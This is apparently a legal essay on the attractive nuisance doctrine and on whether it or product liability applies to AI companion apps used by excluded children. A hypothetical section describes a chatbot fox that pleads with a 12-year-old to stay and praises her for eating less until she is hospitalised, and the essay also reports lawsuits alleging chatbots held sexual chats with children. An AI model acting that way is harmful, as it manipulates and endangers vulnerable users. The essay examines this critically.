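Justice John Clarke dissented, joined by Chief Justice William Howard Taft and Justice William Day. He wrote that the cellar looked like a swimming pool with brick sides and lay within 120 feet of a highway, beside a city of about 10,000 people. The land had been unfenced for years and had no warning sign. Clarke thought a jury could reasonably conclude that the company should have expected children, and he objected to a "harsh rule which makes trespassers of little children".

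State courts could decide the question for themselves, and they had already split. The zinc company's lawyers gave the U.S. Supreme Court a list of decisions from 14 states that had accepted the turntable rule and 11 that had rejected it. Some courts that required allurement also softened the requirement. In *Arkansas Power & Light Company v. Kilpatrick* (1932), the Arkansas Supreme Court said an owner could be liable for a danger that was not itself attractive if it stood right beside something attractive but harmless.

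### The Restatement test

In 1934 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, published a summary of tort law called the Restatement of Torts. It left the allurement requirement out of section 339, on trespassing children. The Institute revised the section slightly for its second Restatement, published in 1965, and most states now follow some version of it. Under the Restatement test, a child has to prove all five of these conditions:

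1. The owner knows, or has reason to know, that children are likely to trespass where the danger is.
2. The owner knows, or has reason to know, of an artificial condition there, and should realise that it exposes children to an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.
3. The children are too young to notice the danger or understand the risk.
4. The benefit of keeping the thing as it is, and the burden of making it safe, are slight compared with the risk to children.
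5. The owner fails to take reasonable care to remove the danger or protect the children in some other way.

The name "attractive nuisance" is now misleading, because a child no longer has to prove that something on the land attracted them. Attraction can still help show that the owner had reason to expect children, as with a pond full of frogs. Today, the parents in Iola would not have to show that their sons saw the water from the road, but they would still have to show that the company had reason to expect children on its land.

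Under the Restatement, an owner has "reason to know" something when the owner already has information from which a sensible person would conclude it. So owners don't have to patrol their boundaries to find out whether children are coming in.

The outcomes of two Ohio swimming pool cases depended on what the owners could expect. In *Elliott v. Nagy* (1986), a 19-month-old girl died in a pool while visiting her grandparents nearby. The Supreme Court of Ohio ruled against her family because the pool's owners couldn't have foreseen that a visiting toddler would wander into their yard.

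The other child, five-year-old Chance Lattea, lived next door to Jeffrey and Stacey Stanley, who had bought a house with a pool that nobody had used for three years. The Stanleys removed the pool's tarpaulin and the fencing on two sides, and let rainwater collect to a depth of more than six feet. The pool had no ladder, its sides became slimy, and frogs began living in it. In March 1997 Chance fell in and drowned, apparently after going to look at the frogs. His mother, Cher Bennett, seems to have drowned trying to save him.

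The lower courts dismissed the family's case because Chance and his mother were trespassers. In *Bennett v. Stanley* (2001), Justice Paul Pfeifer revived it and adopted the Restatement test for Ohio, which had rejected the turntable rule in 1907. The Stanleys had seen the neighbours' children outside unsupervised, and Stacey Stanley had once called Chance over to fetch a dog. A jury could find that the Stanleys should have expected him to explore.

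Pfeifer also held that if Cher Bennett had gone in to rescue her son from an attractive nuisance, the Stanleys owed her ordinary care as well. He sent the case back for trial but warned that it was "by no means a guaranteed winner". The family still had to prove the other conditions, and even then the Stanleys would have owed only ordinary care.

The weighing of burdens and benefits is clearest where a useful object has a simple fix. Railways needed their turntables, but a latch could have kept children off many of them. The unused pool in *Bennett* did the Stanleys little good, and they could have left the fence and tarpaulin where they were. In *Nolley v. Chicago, Milwaukee, St. Paul and Pacific Railroad* (1950), by contrast, the child had already crawled over the railway's fences, and a federal appeals court ruled against him, saying that only something like a castle wall would have kept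 him out.

### Dangers a child should understand

Many claims fail because judges think the child understood the danger. In *Holland*, nine-year-old Kevin Holland was standing by a railway track in Washington, D.C. when a twelve-year-old friend, riding past on a freight train, grabbed him. Kevin fell and the train injured his leg. A majority of the District's highest court held that a moving train is so obviously dangerous that any nine-year-old allowed out alone would understand the risk, and the case therefore never reached a jury.

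Nebeker borrowed a California court's contrast between a noisy train and the dangers of silent high-voltage electricity and a still swimming pool. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania quoted the same California opinion in 2007 and concluded that even young children can recognize the danger of a moving train.

Three judges dissented in *Holland*. Judge John Ferren called it "nonsense" to say that every child understands every train. He argued that a six-year-old understands less than a fourteen-year-old, and that a slow freight train can look safe. If railways nearly always win under the Restatement test, that is a reason to trust the test with the occasional hard case. The dissent seems right about the wording of section 339, which depends on what the children concerned failed to understand. The majority's approach is quicker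 and more predictable, and it spares railways from defending claims they would probably win.

The Texas Supreme Court considered a case involving an older boy and a less familiar danger. Billy Byrum, aged 14, had been drinking when he climbed a 90-foot electricity tower one night. His friends stood below and shouted that he could be electrocuted. He never touched a wire, but as he started down, electricity jumped through the air and killed him, which engineers call arcing. His mother, Jackie Timmons, argued that neither she nor Billy had known electricity could do this.

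In *Texas Utilities Electric Co. v. Timmons*, Justice Nathan Hecht (1997) ruled for the power company because Billy knew that electricity was dangerous and that he shouldn't be up there, even if he didn't know exactly how it could kill him. Justice Rose Spector dissented. She thought arcing was the sort of hidden danger the rule was meant for, and when she asked around the court, she found that very few people had heard of it. Billy had been in special education classes for three years, and Spector thought a jury should consider whether he had the mental capacity of an ordinary fourteen-year-old.

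Texas Utilities also argued that Billy was too old for the rule, but neither the majority nor the dissent accepted a fixed age limit. Hecht quoted the Restatement's observation that the child was twelve or younger in the great majority of successful cases. The Restatement also allows for dangers that a teenager may reasonably fail to appreciate even though an adult would be expected to. A fifteen-year-old can therefore win, but usually needs to show an unfamiliar danger or unusual immaturity.

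### Natural hazards and lesser injuries

The Restatement test covers only artificial conditions, so it does not apply when a child falls from a natural cliff or drowns in a river. The Institute left open whether courts might extend it to natural hazards. Courts have often been reluctant to do so, partly because cliffs and rivers are common and would be expensive to fence.

The distinction can be awkward to apply to water. A farmer's dug pond may be no different from the natural one in the next field, and many courts expect children to know that they could drown in either. In 1950 the Texas Supreme Court rejected a claim over a fourteen-year-old who drowned in a pit of water, because a normal boy of that age would understand the danger of swimming there. The Stanleys' pool had frogs and tadpoles like a pond, but it also had steep, slippery walls that a five-year-old couldn't climb.

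Section 339 requires a risk of death or serious bodily harm, so an owner doesn't have to remove every nail that might scratch a child. The section doesn't address children who are only frightened or upset by something on the land. In *Bennett*, the family also sued over the distress of Chance's three-year-old half-sister, who had seen the drownings, but Pfeifer didn't discuss whether the new rule covered her.

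### What fences and signs have counted for

A bare "keep out" sign does little for the owner under this rule because it establishes only that the child was trespassing, and the rule applies only to trespassing children. A sign that explains the danger is more useful because it may have taught the child about the risk, and a fence may have physically kept the child out.

The Texas tower had a small metal sign warning people to keep away because the wires were heavily electrified, and a barricade of steel and barbed wire surrounded the tower between 12 and 16 feet above the ground. In two earlier Texas cases, the courts had let claims go forward after electricity injured or killed teenagers on towers with climbing spikes all the way up and no signs or guards. Hecht called these differences critical. He treated the sign and barricade mainly as evidence that Billy knew the danger, so he never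 had to decide whether they amounted to reasonable care.

Spector pointed out that the sign was faded, barely larger than a dollar bill, the same grey as the tower and fixed to its less visible side. Children had loosened the barbed wire by climbing round it, and one witness compared the tower to monkey bars. A company seems to deserve little credit for a barrier that neighbourhood children routinely got past, although Texas Utilities said it had received no reports of this.

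A barrier can also show that the owner expected trespassers. According to the lower appeal court's opinion in *Timmons* (available on Justia, a legal website), the company added the barricade in 1981 or 1982 to stop unauthorised people from climbing too high. An owner who has built something to stop climbers will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen them. Still, an owner who puts up a good barrier is better off than one who does nothing, because the child must also prove that the owner failed to take reasonable care.

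A child's age affects whether a warning is enough. According to the Restatement's commentary, a warning may be all that a reasonable owner can offer when the hazard itself can't be made safe, as in a busy railway yard. That is enough for children old enough to understand and heed the warning, but the owner may have to do more for younger ones. A sign about sulphuric acid might have saved the eleven-year-old in Iola, but it would have meant nothing to Chance Lattea, who was five.

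Owners have fared worst when they knew a fence was broken or took it down themselves. In *Cooke*, the gap in the fence led straight to the turntable, and the Stanleys removed fencing the previous owners had left in place. But owners have no general duty to fence. Nebeker noted that American courts don't usually require railways to fence their tracks unless a statute requires it.

### Jolley v Sutton and Rowland v. Christian

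English law took longer to protect trespassing children reliably. Twenty years after *Cooke*, the House of Lords returned to a harsh rule and rejected a claim over a four-year-old killed by colliery machinery. It changed course in *British Railways Board v Herrington* (1972), after a child reached a railway line through a fence the Board knew was broken. The judges held that landowners owed even trespassers a duty of common humanity.

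Parliament replaced that duty with the Occupiers' Liability Act 1984. The Act protects trespassers of any age if the occupier knows or has reason to believe that there is a danger and that someone may come near it, and can reasonably be expected to offer some protection. A reasonable warning can be enough to meet this duty. English courts therefore don't need a separate attractive nuisance rule for children, although a child's age still affects what is reasonable.

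*Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000) is the leading modern English case on tempting objects, although the injured boy was a lawful visitor. The council had left a rotting boat, marked with a "do not touch" notice, on the grounds of a housing estate for at least two years. Justin Jolley, aged 14, and a friend decided to repair it. They jacked it up, and it fell on Justin and paralysed him.

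The Court of Appeal rejected Justin's claim because the council could have foreseen children falling through the rotten planks, but not two boys trying to restore the boat from underneath. The House of Lords disagreed, reasoning that children often hurt themselves in unexpected ways, so it was enough that the council should have expected them to meddle with the boat and get injured somehow. The trial judge had reduced his compensation by a quarter because Justin had been careless.

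How broadly a court describes a risk can decide a case for either side. *Jolley* and *Timmons* both concerned fourteen-year-olds and accidents that happened in an unexpected way. In *Timmons*, the Texas case, the boy's claim failed because he understood the general danger, even though he didn't know about arcing. The English council in *Jolley* was liable for an accident involving repairs it hadn't foreseen, because it could foresee the danger in general terms.

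California has gone further than the Restatement. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest cut his hand badly on a cracked tap handle in his host's bathroom. The host knew about the crack and hadn't warned him. Under the old categories, owners owed less care to a social guest than to a customer. The California Supreme Court abandoned the categories and held that owners owe reasonable care to everyone, including trespassers. To decide whether to make an exception, courts consider factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the owner was, and how a duty would burden the owner and affect the community.

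A trespassing child in California therefore doesn't need to prove the five Restatement conditions. The trespass is still relevant, because the owner may have had less reason to expect the child, but it no longer settles what the owner owes. By 1981 courts in Colorado, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New York and Rhode Island had also adopted a single standard. Nebeker refused to do the same in *Holland*, observing that most courts had kept trespassers separate when they merged the other categories.

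In 1971, three years after *Rowland*, the California legislature passed a law protecting railways from liability to people who trespass on trains.

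## The view that engaging AI features are an attractive nuisance

On this view, a company with an adults-only chatbot may owe care to a twelve-year-old who types in a false birth date, just as a homeowner with an unfenced pool can owe care to the child next door. Some legal scholars have made this argument about apps in general, and one family used it in court against two social media companies. Nobody seems to have used it in court against an AI company yet.

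### The argument from the unfenced pool

In *Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate*, Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff (2025) discuss social media, gambling apps and AI together. Age gating an app means making access to it, or the rules inside it, depend on the user's age. They want courts to hold a company liable if it knows its app can harm minors, forbids minors to use it, and then does too little to keep them out. They compare such a company to the owner of a pool without a fence.

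The comparison is less harsh on apps than it sounds. Lawrence and colleagues accept that social media, like a pool, can give people joy and company, and that such benefits can justify serious risks. Nobody asks the owner to drain the pool, but the owner might not build a fence without the threat of a lawsuit, because the owner pays for it and it mostly protects other people's children.

A court could accept this argument without deciding whether children belong on a companion app. The company's own terms already exclude them, so the court would only ask whether the company made a reasonable effort to enforce that exclusion.

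Lawrence and colleagues don't expect a perfect gate and see an advantage in an imperfect one, which would stop most new users from starting but let someone who already depended on the app find a way back in. The children who get past a good gate may be the ones most attached to a chatbot, so a company that did nothing beyond the gate could neglect the users most likely to need care.

Putnam and Martin (2025), in *Everything New is Old Again*, go further and treat virtual spaces as premises. They write mainly about virtual reality worlds, where people meet as animated figures, and they want the companies that run them to owe users what a hotel or car park owner owes visitors. Their proposal includes attractive nuisance. Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook all bar children under 13, yet by 2021 about 2.6 million American children aged 8 to 12 had used Snapchat alone. Putnam and Martin think none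 of these companies can "plausibly deny awareness of children's usage".

The ban is only part of that evidence. American privacy law has special rules about collecting data from children under 13, and many companies chose that age limit to avoid those rules, so the limit may be weak evidence that a company thought its product dangerous. The rules don't explain an adults-only limit as easily. Putnam and Martin describe a closer parallel in Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual reality platform, which was nominally closed to under-18s in 2021. Researchers made 100 five-minute visits and found minors on 66 of them.

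Putnam and Martin also want courts to count what a company would have discovered if it had looked, so that it gains nothing by not looking. They take this standard from cases about invited guests. The Restatement test for trespassing children is more lenient to owners, because courts count only what the owner already has reason to know. A child who relies on that test can't easily claim the standard for guests as well.

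Most of the harms that concern Putnam and Martin come from other users, such as adults who approach children in a virtual world. An AI companion is more like the land cases in this respect, because its own replies cause the alleged harm, much as a landowner's pool causes the harm in those cases.

### MySpace and Rodriguez v. Meta

In 2007, a federal judge in Texas considered whether a website was like premises, in a case about a user who was too young to be allowed on the site. The girl, known in court as Julie Doe, had joined the social network MySpace at 13 by claiming to be 18. MySpace's minimum age was 14, and it automatically applied privacy settings to the accounts of 14- and 15-year-olds, according to RCFP, a press freedom group. The appeal court noted in *Doe v. MySpace* that Julie's lie bypassed all the site's safety features. A 19-year-old man contacted her through the site and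 later sexually assaulted her.

Her lawyers argued that MySpace, like the owner of a building, should protect visitors from foreseeable crimes. The judge refused to extend premises liability to the internet, particularly where the service was free (reproduced in Internet Library). He added that having to check every applicant's age would "stop MySpace's business in its tracks". Stanford CIS (2007) summarises the ruling as a refusal to treat websites as "virtual premises".

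The ruling is weaker authority than it looks, because the judge also dismissed the case under Section 230, the US statute that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of what other people post. *MySpace Suit for Liability for Sexual Assault Dismissed* (2007), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, treats the lack of a duty as a further ground for dismissing the negligence claims. But the appeal court relied on Section 230 alone in 2008 and did not decide whether there was a duty. The judge's practical reasons are also less convincing now. OpenAI predicts its users' ages and continues to operate, and free services can earn a great deal from advertising.

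Tammy Rodriguez of Connecticut sued Meta and Snap in January 2022 after her daughter Selena died by suicide at 11. Selena had used Instagram and Snapchat for about two years, although both barred children under 13. A witness testifying to the Senate Commerce Committee called the suit the first product liability claim against a social media company over an injured child.

In their *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2022), Rodriguez's lawyers, Jennie Lee Anderson and Matthew Bergman, argued attractive nuisance as part of the negligence claim rather than separately. They alleged that Meta and Snap had designed their platforms to be "both attractive and harmful to underage users", and that the companies owed minors a heightened duty of care because adolescents' brains are still developing. They also called children on the platforms "business invitees", the legal term for customers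 on someone's premises. They cited Meta's new name, which refers to the "metaverse", as evidence that the company saw itself as the owner of a digital place.

No court appears to have ruled on the attractive nuisance part of the case. The federal court for northern California listed the case in its *Order Setting Initial Conference* as related to a large consolidated proceeding, where lawyers for the families filed a joint master complaint. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that several features of the platforms counted as products, so the companies owed users a duty to design them reasonably safely. Having found that duty, she declined to consider whether the companies owed users any other.

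Gonzalez Rogers rejected a heightened duty. She said the companies had to bear in mind that their users were children, but that this didn't raise the standard. She also dismissed the negligence claims about harm from other users, but allowed the families to try again. Seeking out children while knowing that predators used the same platforms wasn't enough to create a duty, and Putnam and Martin's proposal depends on that kind of duty. The judge counted TikTok's written ban on criminal activity slightly in its favour, which gives some support to the view that written exclusions matter.

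Lawyers in AI cases have chosen claims other than attractive nuisance. A Virginia family sued Character Technologies for negligence and strict liability over sexual conversations its chatbot allegedly had with an 11-year-old, as Law360's *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child* (2025) reports. Kentucky used consumer protection and privacy law in the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

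State officials use the imagery of attractive nuisance even when they don't rely on the rule. In *Tennessee Files Lawsuit Against Roblox Over Child Safety Misrepresentations* (2025), Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti compares the gaming platform to a "creepy cargo van" beside a playground, but the state is suing Roblox for misleading consumers. In the Arkansas Attorney General's *Complaint for Damages* (2026), Arkansas accuses Roblox of leaving "the front door unlocked," but its main claim is public nuisance. Despite the similar name, that is a different doctrine, which concerns interference with a right everyone shares, such as the use of a road, and has no special rule for trespassing children.

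### An invented companion app

A hypothetical free companion app called Burrow bars everyone under 18 in its terms, but nobody checks the birth date users enter at sign-up. Its characters are cartoon animals that remember what users tell them and plead with users to stay. Pia, who is 12, enters a false date and talks to a fox every night for five months, at first about her homework and later about her weight. The fox praises her for eating less and less, and she ends up in hospital.

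If a court agreed to treat Burrow as if it were land, Pia's family would have to prove all five conditions of the Restatement test.

The family would probably find it easiest to show that the company had reason to expect children, because a child can open an account in a minute and cartoon animals appeal to children. Replika is a real app that comes close to this. In *AI chatbots want to be friends — or more — with your kid*, Yuen describes half an hour with its "cartoonish avatar", which called her by name and offered a "romantic selfie". She writes that its attention would have thrilled her at 13, though this is an adult's guess about her younger self.

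Burrow's owner could reply that plenty of adults like cartoons, that no employee reads private chats, and that a company shouldn't have to search its users' conversations, just as a landowner doesn't have to patrol the boundary. That might be a good answer in the first week, but after five months the company's servers hold dozens of messages about Pia's homework, and its own software has answered every one. Courts haven't settled whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. In the turntable case, though, the US Supreme Court let a jury rule against a railway whose employee had seen boys playing and never told the people in charge.

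The family would find it harder to prove that the company should have realised Burrow exposed children to an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. Deep water can kill any toddler who falls in, while most children who talk to a cartoon fox will come to no serious harm. The family could answer that most children who go near a pool don't drown either. They could add that the danger lies in a trusted character that agrees with a sick child at two in the morning, and that the company could have discovered this through testing. Much would depend on evidence of how often such things happen and whether the company had already received reports of them.

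Pia's case depends on whether she understood the danger. She knew she was breaking a rule, but she may have thought "adults only" referred to sexual content. Burrow's owner would point out that the app reminds users they are talking to a computer, and that a twelve-year-old knows people need to eat. Billy Byrum's mother lost the Texas tower case on similar grounds. Pia's family would say she knew about hunger but couldn't see that a friend was making hunger feel sensible. Pia loses if a judge describes the danger broadly, but she probably wins if the judge describes it as her family does.

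The family must also show that the benefit of keeping Burrow as it is and the burden of making it safe are slight compared with the risk. They would do best to ask for modest changes, such as an end to the app's pleas to stay, better replies about food, and a check on users who mention school. Burrow's owner would say that lonely adults value an affectionate companion, and that identity checks would take away their privacy. The owner's argument is strong if the family wants the affection removed altogether, because that would defeat the purpose of a companion app.

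Finally, the family has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Putnam and Martin would excuse a company that followed industry standards and had no affordable way to reduce the harm significantly. Companies once usually just asked users to type a birth date, but OpenAI and Character.AI now do more, so Burrow looks careless by comparison. Under the Restatement, an owner may also protect children in some way other than keeping them out. If the fox had responded well when Pia first mentioned her weight, the company might have a good defence even though its age gate was useless.

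A jury could reasonably find for Pia on all five conditions, but a judge would first have to let the jury apply them to an app.

### No land and nothing to touch

Section 339 applies to people who possess land. It usually covers things like pools, trampolines and tree houses, and courts have generally refused to apply it to animals or movable items. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of anything physical is perhaps the biggest obstacle to their argument. In the California state cases against social media companies, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms weren't products, partly because they aren't tangible.

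Lawrence and colleagues reply that courts have extended old property rules to computers before. A federal court in Ohio let the internet provider CompuServe use a rule against interfering with other people's movable property to stop a company from sending bulk email through its computers, holding that electronic signals were physical enough for the rule to apply. eBay later won a similar ruling against a firm whose software robot was using up its server capacity. But CompuServe and eBay owned machines that somebody else was using without permission. Pia's injury did not involve interference with a machine, so these cases don't help her much.

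A better reply is that landowners owe care because they control their land and know its dangers, and a software company has even more control over its product. Kuhl made a similar point when she let a negligence claim go ahead. *Kids suing social media over addiction find a win amid losses* (The Star, 2023) reports that she contrasted "unsophisticated minors" with companies "who exercised total control over how their platforms functioned".

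That is a good reason for a company to owe Pia care, but the duty doesn't depend on attractive nuisance. That rule only limits a landowner's privilege of owing trespassers very little, and software companies never had that privilege. A company that creates a risk of physical injury usually has to take reasonable care, unless a court finds a reason to exempt it.

So if Pia relies on attractive nuisance, she is asking for an exception to a rule that doesn't apply to her. She would also have to prove that the burden of making Burrow safe was slight compared with the risk, while in an ordinary negligence claim a jury could just ask whether the company had acted reasonably. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove that the platforms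 were an attractive nuisance.

### Closer to a customer than a trespasser

The Stanleys, who owned the pool in *Bennett*, had no business relationship with Chance Lattea and got nothing from him or the neighbours' other children. Burrow's owner gave Pia an account and built a service that greets her by name. The owner also makes money from her if she watches advertisements or pays for extras. On land, that would make her a customer, and the owner would owe her much more than it would owe a trespasser.

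*Social Media Addiction Bid Gets Skeptical Judge Hearing* (Spoto, 2024) reports that Josh Autry, a lawyer for families in the California cases, used a comparison of this kind. He asked Kuhl to imagine a "Meta music festival" that invited children without their parents and sent them to private areas with strangers. The children in this comparison are not trespassing, because the festival invited them.

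People who favour the attractive nuisance comparison haven't fully settled whether a child user is a trespasser or an invited visitor. Rodriguez's lawyers used "attractive nuisances" and "business invitees" in the same sentence. Putnam and Martin rely on the rule for trespassing children but also stress that platforms invite users in and profit from them. Lawrence and colleagues recall the old theory, which Holmes also used, that tempting a child amounts to an invitation, which would make the child a lawful visitor.

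The objection is correct, but it doesn't help Burrow's owner. To show that Pia isn't like a trespasser, the company has to show that she is like a user. It then has to explain why she should get less care than its other users, and for that it would have to rely on the terms again.

Perhaps neither word suits Pia, who confided in the fox for five months. Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, says in *The Law of Attachment* that an AI companion is "a new kind of relationship", and that lawmakers go wrong if they treat it only as a product or a service. Under her approach, what happened between Pia and the fox would matter more than how Pia got in.

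### Emotional harm

A chatbot can affect a child's body only through what the child thinks, feels and does, whereas a railroad turntable can crush a foot directly. Section 339 covers physical harm from a risk of death or serious bodily injury. Rodriguez's lawyers seem to have had such limits in mind when they alleged that Selena suffered "severe mental harm, leading to physical injury".

Pia's malnutrition is a bodily injury even though a conversation helped to cause it, and so is a death by suicide. The section doesn't require the danger to be mechanical. Her family would still have to prove that the fox caused her illness, which is much harder than proving that a turntable caused a broken foot. Suicide cases are harder still, because courts have traditionally hesitated to hold one person responsible for another's decision to die.

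The reply doesn't work for a child who is only lonely, or who sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends. These may be the most common harms of an engaging companion, and the attractive nuisance doctrine doesn't cover them. Ordinary negligence law also limits claims for emotional injury without physical harm, so such a child might have a stronger claim under a statute.

### Teenagers and adults

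Most children who win attractive nuisance cases are 12 or younger, while many of the young people in the AI lawsuits are teenagers. Adam Raine was 16. In a 1949 case that Putnam and Martin quote, the Louisiana Supreme Court described the rule as protecting "children of tender years", a phrase most people would not use for a 16-year-old.

The Restatement may still protect teenagers, because it allows for dangers that an adult would recognise and a teenager might not. A sixteen-year-old knows that a cliff is dangerous but may never have heard of anyone becoming ill through a chatbot. Rodriguez's lawyers argued more generally that adolescents have undeveloped impulse control. That argument is a poor fit for section 339, which requires that the child did not understand the danger. A teenager who understands a danger but can't resist it doesn't meet that requirement.

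Lawrence and colleagues note that the law has kept minors away from various products and places for almost two centuries. A shop can't sell whisky to a seventeen-year-old, for example, however well he understands the risks of drinking. But attractive nuisance has no such fixed age limit. If Burrow's terms bar everyone under 18, they exclude a seventeen-year-old as well as Pia, but the rule would probably protect only Pia.

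Section 339 covers only children, so it does not protect an adult who talks to an assistant about suicide in breach of its terms, even though that adult may be in greater danger than any child on Burrow. The rule therefore cannot provide a single answer for all excluded users.

### A lure that somebody designed

The zinc company in Iola had no interest in attracting boys to its cellar, but Burrow's designers worked on the fox's voice, memory and apparent reluctance to say goodbye so that people would come back. One could therefore argue that attractive nuisance is a rule about careless owners, and that a company that sets out to attract people has done something different and worse.

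This difference is easy to exaggerate. People also design swimming pools to attract their families and guests, and the pools happen to attract the child next door. If Burrow's designers made the fox for lonely adults and should have known that it would also charm twelve-year-olds, they are in much the same position as the pool's owner. The analogy works well for the evening when Pia signs up.

The comparison to a pool works less well as the months go by. A pool is the same for every child and can't call one back after she has gone home, whereas Burrow stores what Pia likes, uses it in the next conversation and pleads with her when she tries to leave. By the fifth month, she is still using it partly because the company's software keeps asking her to.

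Some companies may have wanted children as users. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) quotes one of three complaints from September 2025, in which the lawyers allege that the makers of Character.AI "marketed to children" and put a child-safe rating on it. If a court finds that true, the children were intended users, and we don't need the attractive nuisance doctrine to explain why the company owed them care.

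Courts have long held people liable for harm caused by bait they set out. In *Townsend v Wathen* (1808), an English court made a landowner pay for his neighbour's dogs, which had followed the smell of meat into his traps.

A designed lure therefore strengthens Pia's claim, because it makes her presence easier to foresee and the company more blameworthy. But it also makes her less of a trespasser, which weakens the analogy to attractive nuisance. When the lure is aimed at children, the case falls outside that doctrine.

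### What a court could borrow

A judge is unlikely to base a chatbot company's duty on section 339, and has little reason to try. Much of the reasoning in the land cases is ordinary negligence reasoning, so a lawyer could cite them in a negligence claim without arguing that software is land, and the judge could use them to decide whether the company behaved reasonably. Under those cases, a "keep out" notice doesn't end an owner's responsibility to a child who predictably ignores it. The cases also support treating a barrier that children routinely get past as weak evidence of care, and judging a warning by how a child of that age would understand it.

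Other parts of the rule should not apply to AI products. The rule covers only death and serious injury, requires that the burden on the landowner be slight, and excludes adults. These limits make sense when people enter land without permission, but a company that gives someone an account and answers their messages should not get the same protection.

The comparison applies more widely in morality than in law. Most people already believe that a pool owner who knows children live next door should put up a fence, even if the children have been told to stay away, because a small child can't be expected to protect herself from a danger she doesn't understand. An adult in the middle of a psychotic episode may be no better able to protect himself, and that is a reason to take care of him too, even though courts wouldn't treat him as a trespassing child.

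## The view that product liability already protects foreseeable users

Supporters of product liability see no need to compare a chatbot to a swimming pool, because manufacturers have owed care to strangers for more than a century. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Donald MacPherson was thrown from his car when one of its wooden wheels collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. New York's highest court held that Buick still owed him care, because the company could foresee that a badly made car would injure whoever drove it.

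On this view, a company that can foresee a twelve-year-old using its companion app has to design the app with her in mind, even if its terms exclude her. The argument also covers the adults whom the attractive nuisance rule leaves out. A company with a popular chatbot can foresee that some adults will talk to it about suicide, regardless of its usage policy.

But courts have not always agreed that a maker must design for every user it can foresee. They disagreed most openly about disposable cigarette lighters. Companies made the lighters for adults, but small children used them to start fires.

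### The cigarette lighter cases

In October 1985, three-year-old Kenneth Hempstead took a BIC lighter from his stepfather's trousers and set fire to the bedding of his baby brother, Zachary Griggs, who was seriously injured. Their mother had seen BIC's warning to keep lighters away from children, and she and Kenneth's stepfather had already disciplined him twice for trying to light matches or a lighter. The parents sued BIC for not making the lighter child-resistant.

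In the Third Circuit's *Griggs v. Bic Corporation* (1992), Judge Max Rosenn reached different conclusions on strict liability and negligence. Under Pennsylvania's version of strict liability, a product was defective only if it was unsafe for its intended use, and Rosenn took that to mean use by an intended user. An adult could use the lighter safely, so the strict liability claim failed even though BIC could foresee children playing with it.

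Negligence covered more people. For that claim, Rosenn asked whether BIC had acted reasonably toward anyone it could foresee harming. According to federal estimates, children playing with lighters started fires that killed about 120 people a year and injured at least 750. The damage came to 60 to 75 cents per lighter sold, when a lighter cost less than a dollar. For purposes of its motion, BIC had conceded that it could foresee these fires and that a child-resistant lighter was feasible. Rosenn sent the negligence claim back to the trial court, where a jury could also consider whether the parents' carelessness excused BIC.

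In *Griggs*, strict liability was the harder claim because it protected only BIC's intended users. Lawyers usually think of it as the easier claim, since the injured person doesn't have to prove fault.

Pennsylvania's own Supreme Court agreed eleven years later in *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003). Two-year-old Jerome Campbell had pulled his mother's purse down from the top of the refrigerator, found a lighter in it and started a fire that killed him, his mother and another of her children. Chief Justice Ralph Cappy admitted that there was "some visceral appeal" in making a manufacturer strictly liable to every foreseeable user, but he thought foreseeability belonged to negligence. He let the negligence claim continue because there was evidence that a child-resistant lighter would cost only slightly more, and no evidence that adults gained anything from a lighter that wasn't child-resistant.

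Justice Thomas Saylor agreed with the result but thought it artificial to separate a product's design from the company's conduct. A company chooses its designs, so a court that condemns a design is criticising the company's choice. Saylor quoted two scholars who compared the distinction to a professor telling a student that her brief is awful but that this is no comment on her skill. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania overruled the 1978 decision that Cappy had relied on for his strict liability rule, so the intended-user requirement now has much weaker support.

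The Texas case is the most useful one for AI because the judge tried to treat adults and children fairly under a single test. In April 1995, five-year-old Daphne took a lighter from her mother's purse, which was on the top shelf of a closet, and started a fire that severely burned her two-year-old brother, Ruben. Their grandmother had bought the lighter for her bar. She knew child-resistant lighters existed and chose not to buy them.

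A federal court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Ruben's family could sue over the lighter's design. In *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp* (1999), Justice Hecht answered that they could. A company doesn't escape liability by intending its product only for adults. But the family had to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous. Hecht told courts to weigh the risk, including the chance that adults would let children get hold of lighters, against the design's value to its intended adult users.

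Hecht worried that a duty to make everything safe for the least capable person would "hold other users hostage to the lowest common denominator". An expert sailor, for example, may reasonably want a fast boat that a beginner would capsize. He also quoted an earlier Texas opinion on trespassing children, which reasoned that a child may choke on a green apple, but no landowner has to clear the land to bare earth. After his answer, the Fifth Circuit set aside the ruling that had ended the family's case.

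| Case | Strict liability claim | Negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Griggs* | Failed, because the child was not an intended user | Survived, because BIC could foresee him |
| *Phillips* | Failed for the same reason | Survived |
| *Hernandez* | Possible, if the risk outweighed the design's value to adults | Not part of the question |

Elsewhere the result depended mostly on how a state defined a defect. Some courts asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. An adult expects a lighter to light, so these courts mostly ruled for the makers. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire listed five decisions in which judges using this test found no duty to make an adult product child-resistant. Courts that weighed risks against benefits, as in Hecht, mostly left the decision to a jury.

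Under Hecht's test, an "adults only" clause in a chatbot's terms would help to identify the intended users, whose enjoyment a court should weigh. If lonely adults value a companion that remembers them and says it missed them, the company could count that as a benefit, but the clause wouldn't stop the court from weighing harm to children against it.

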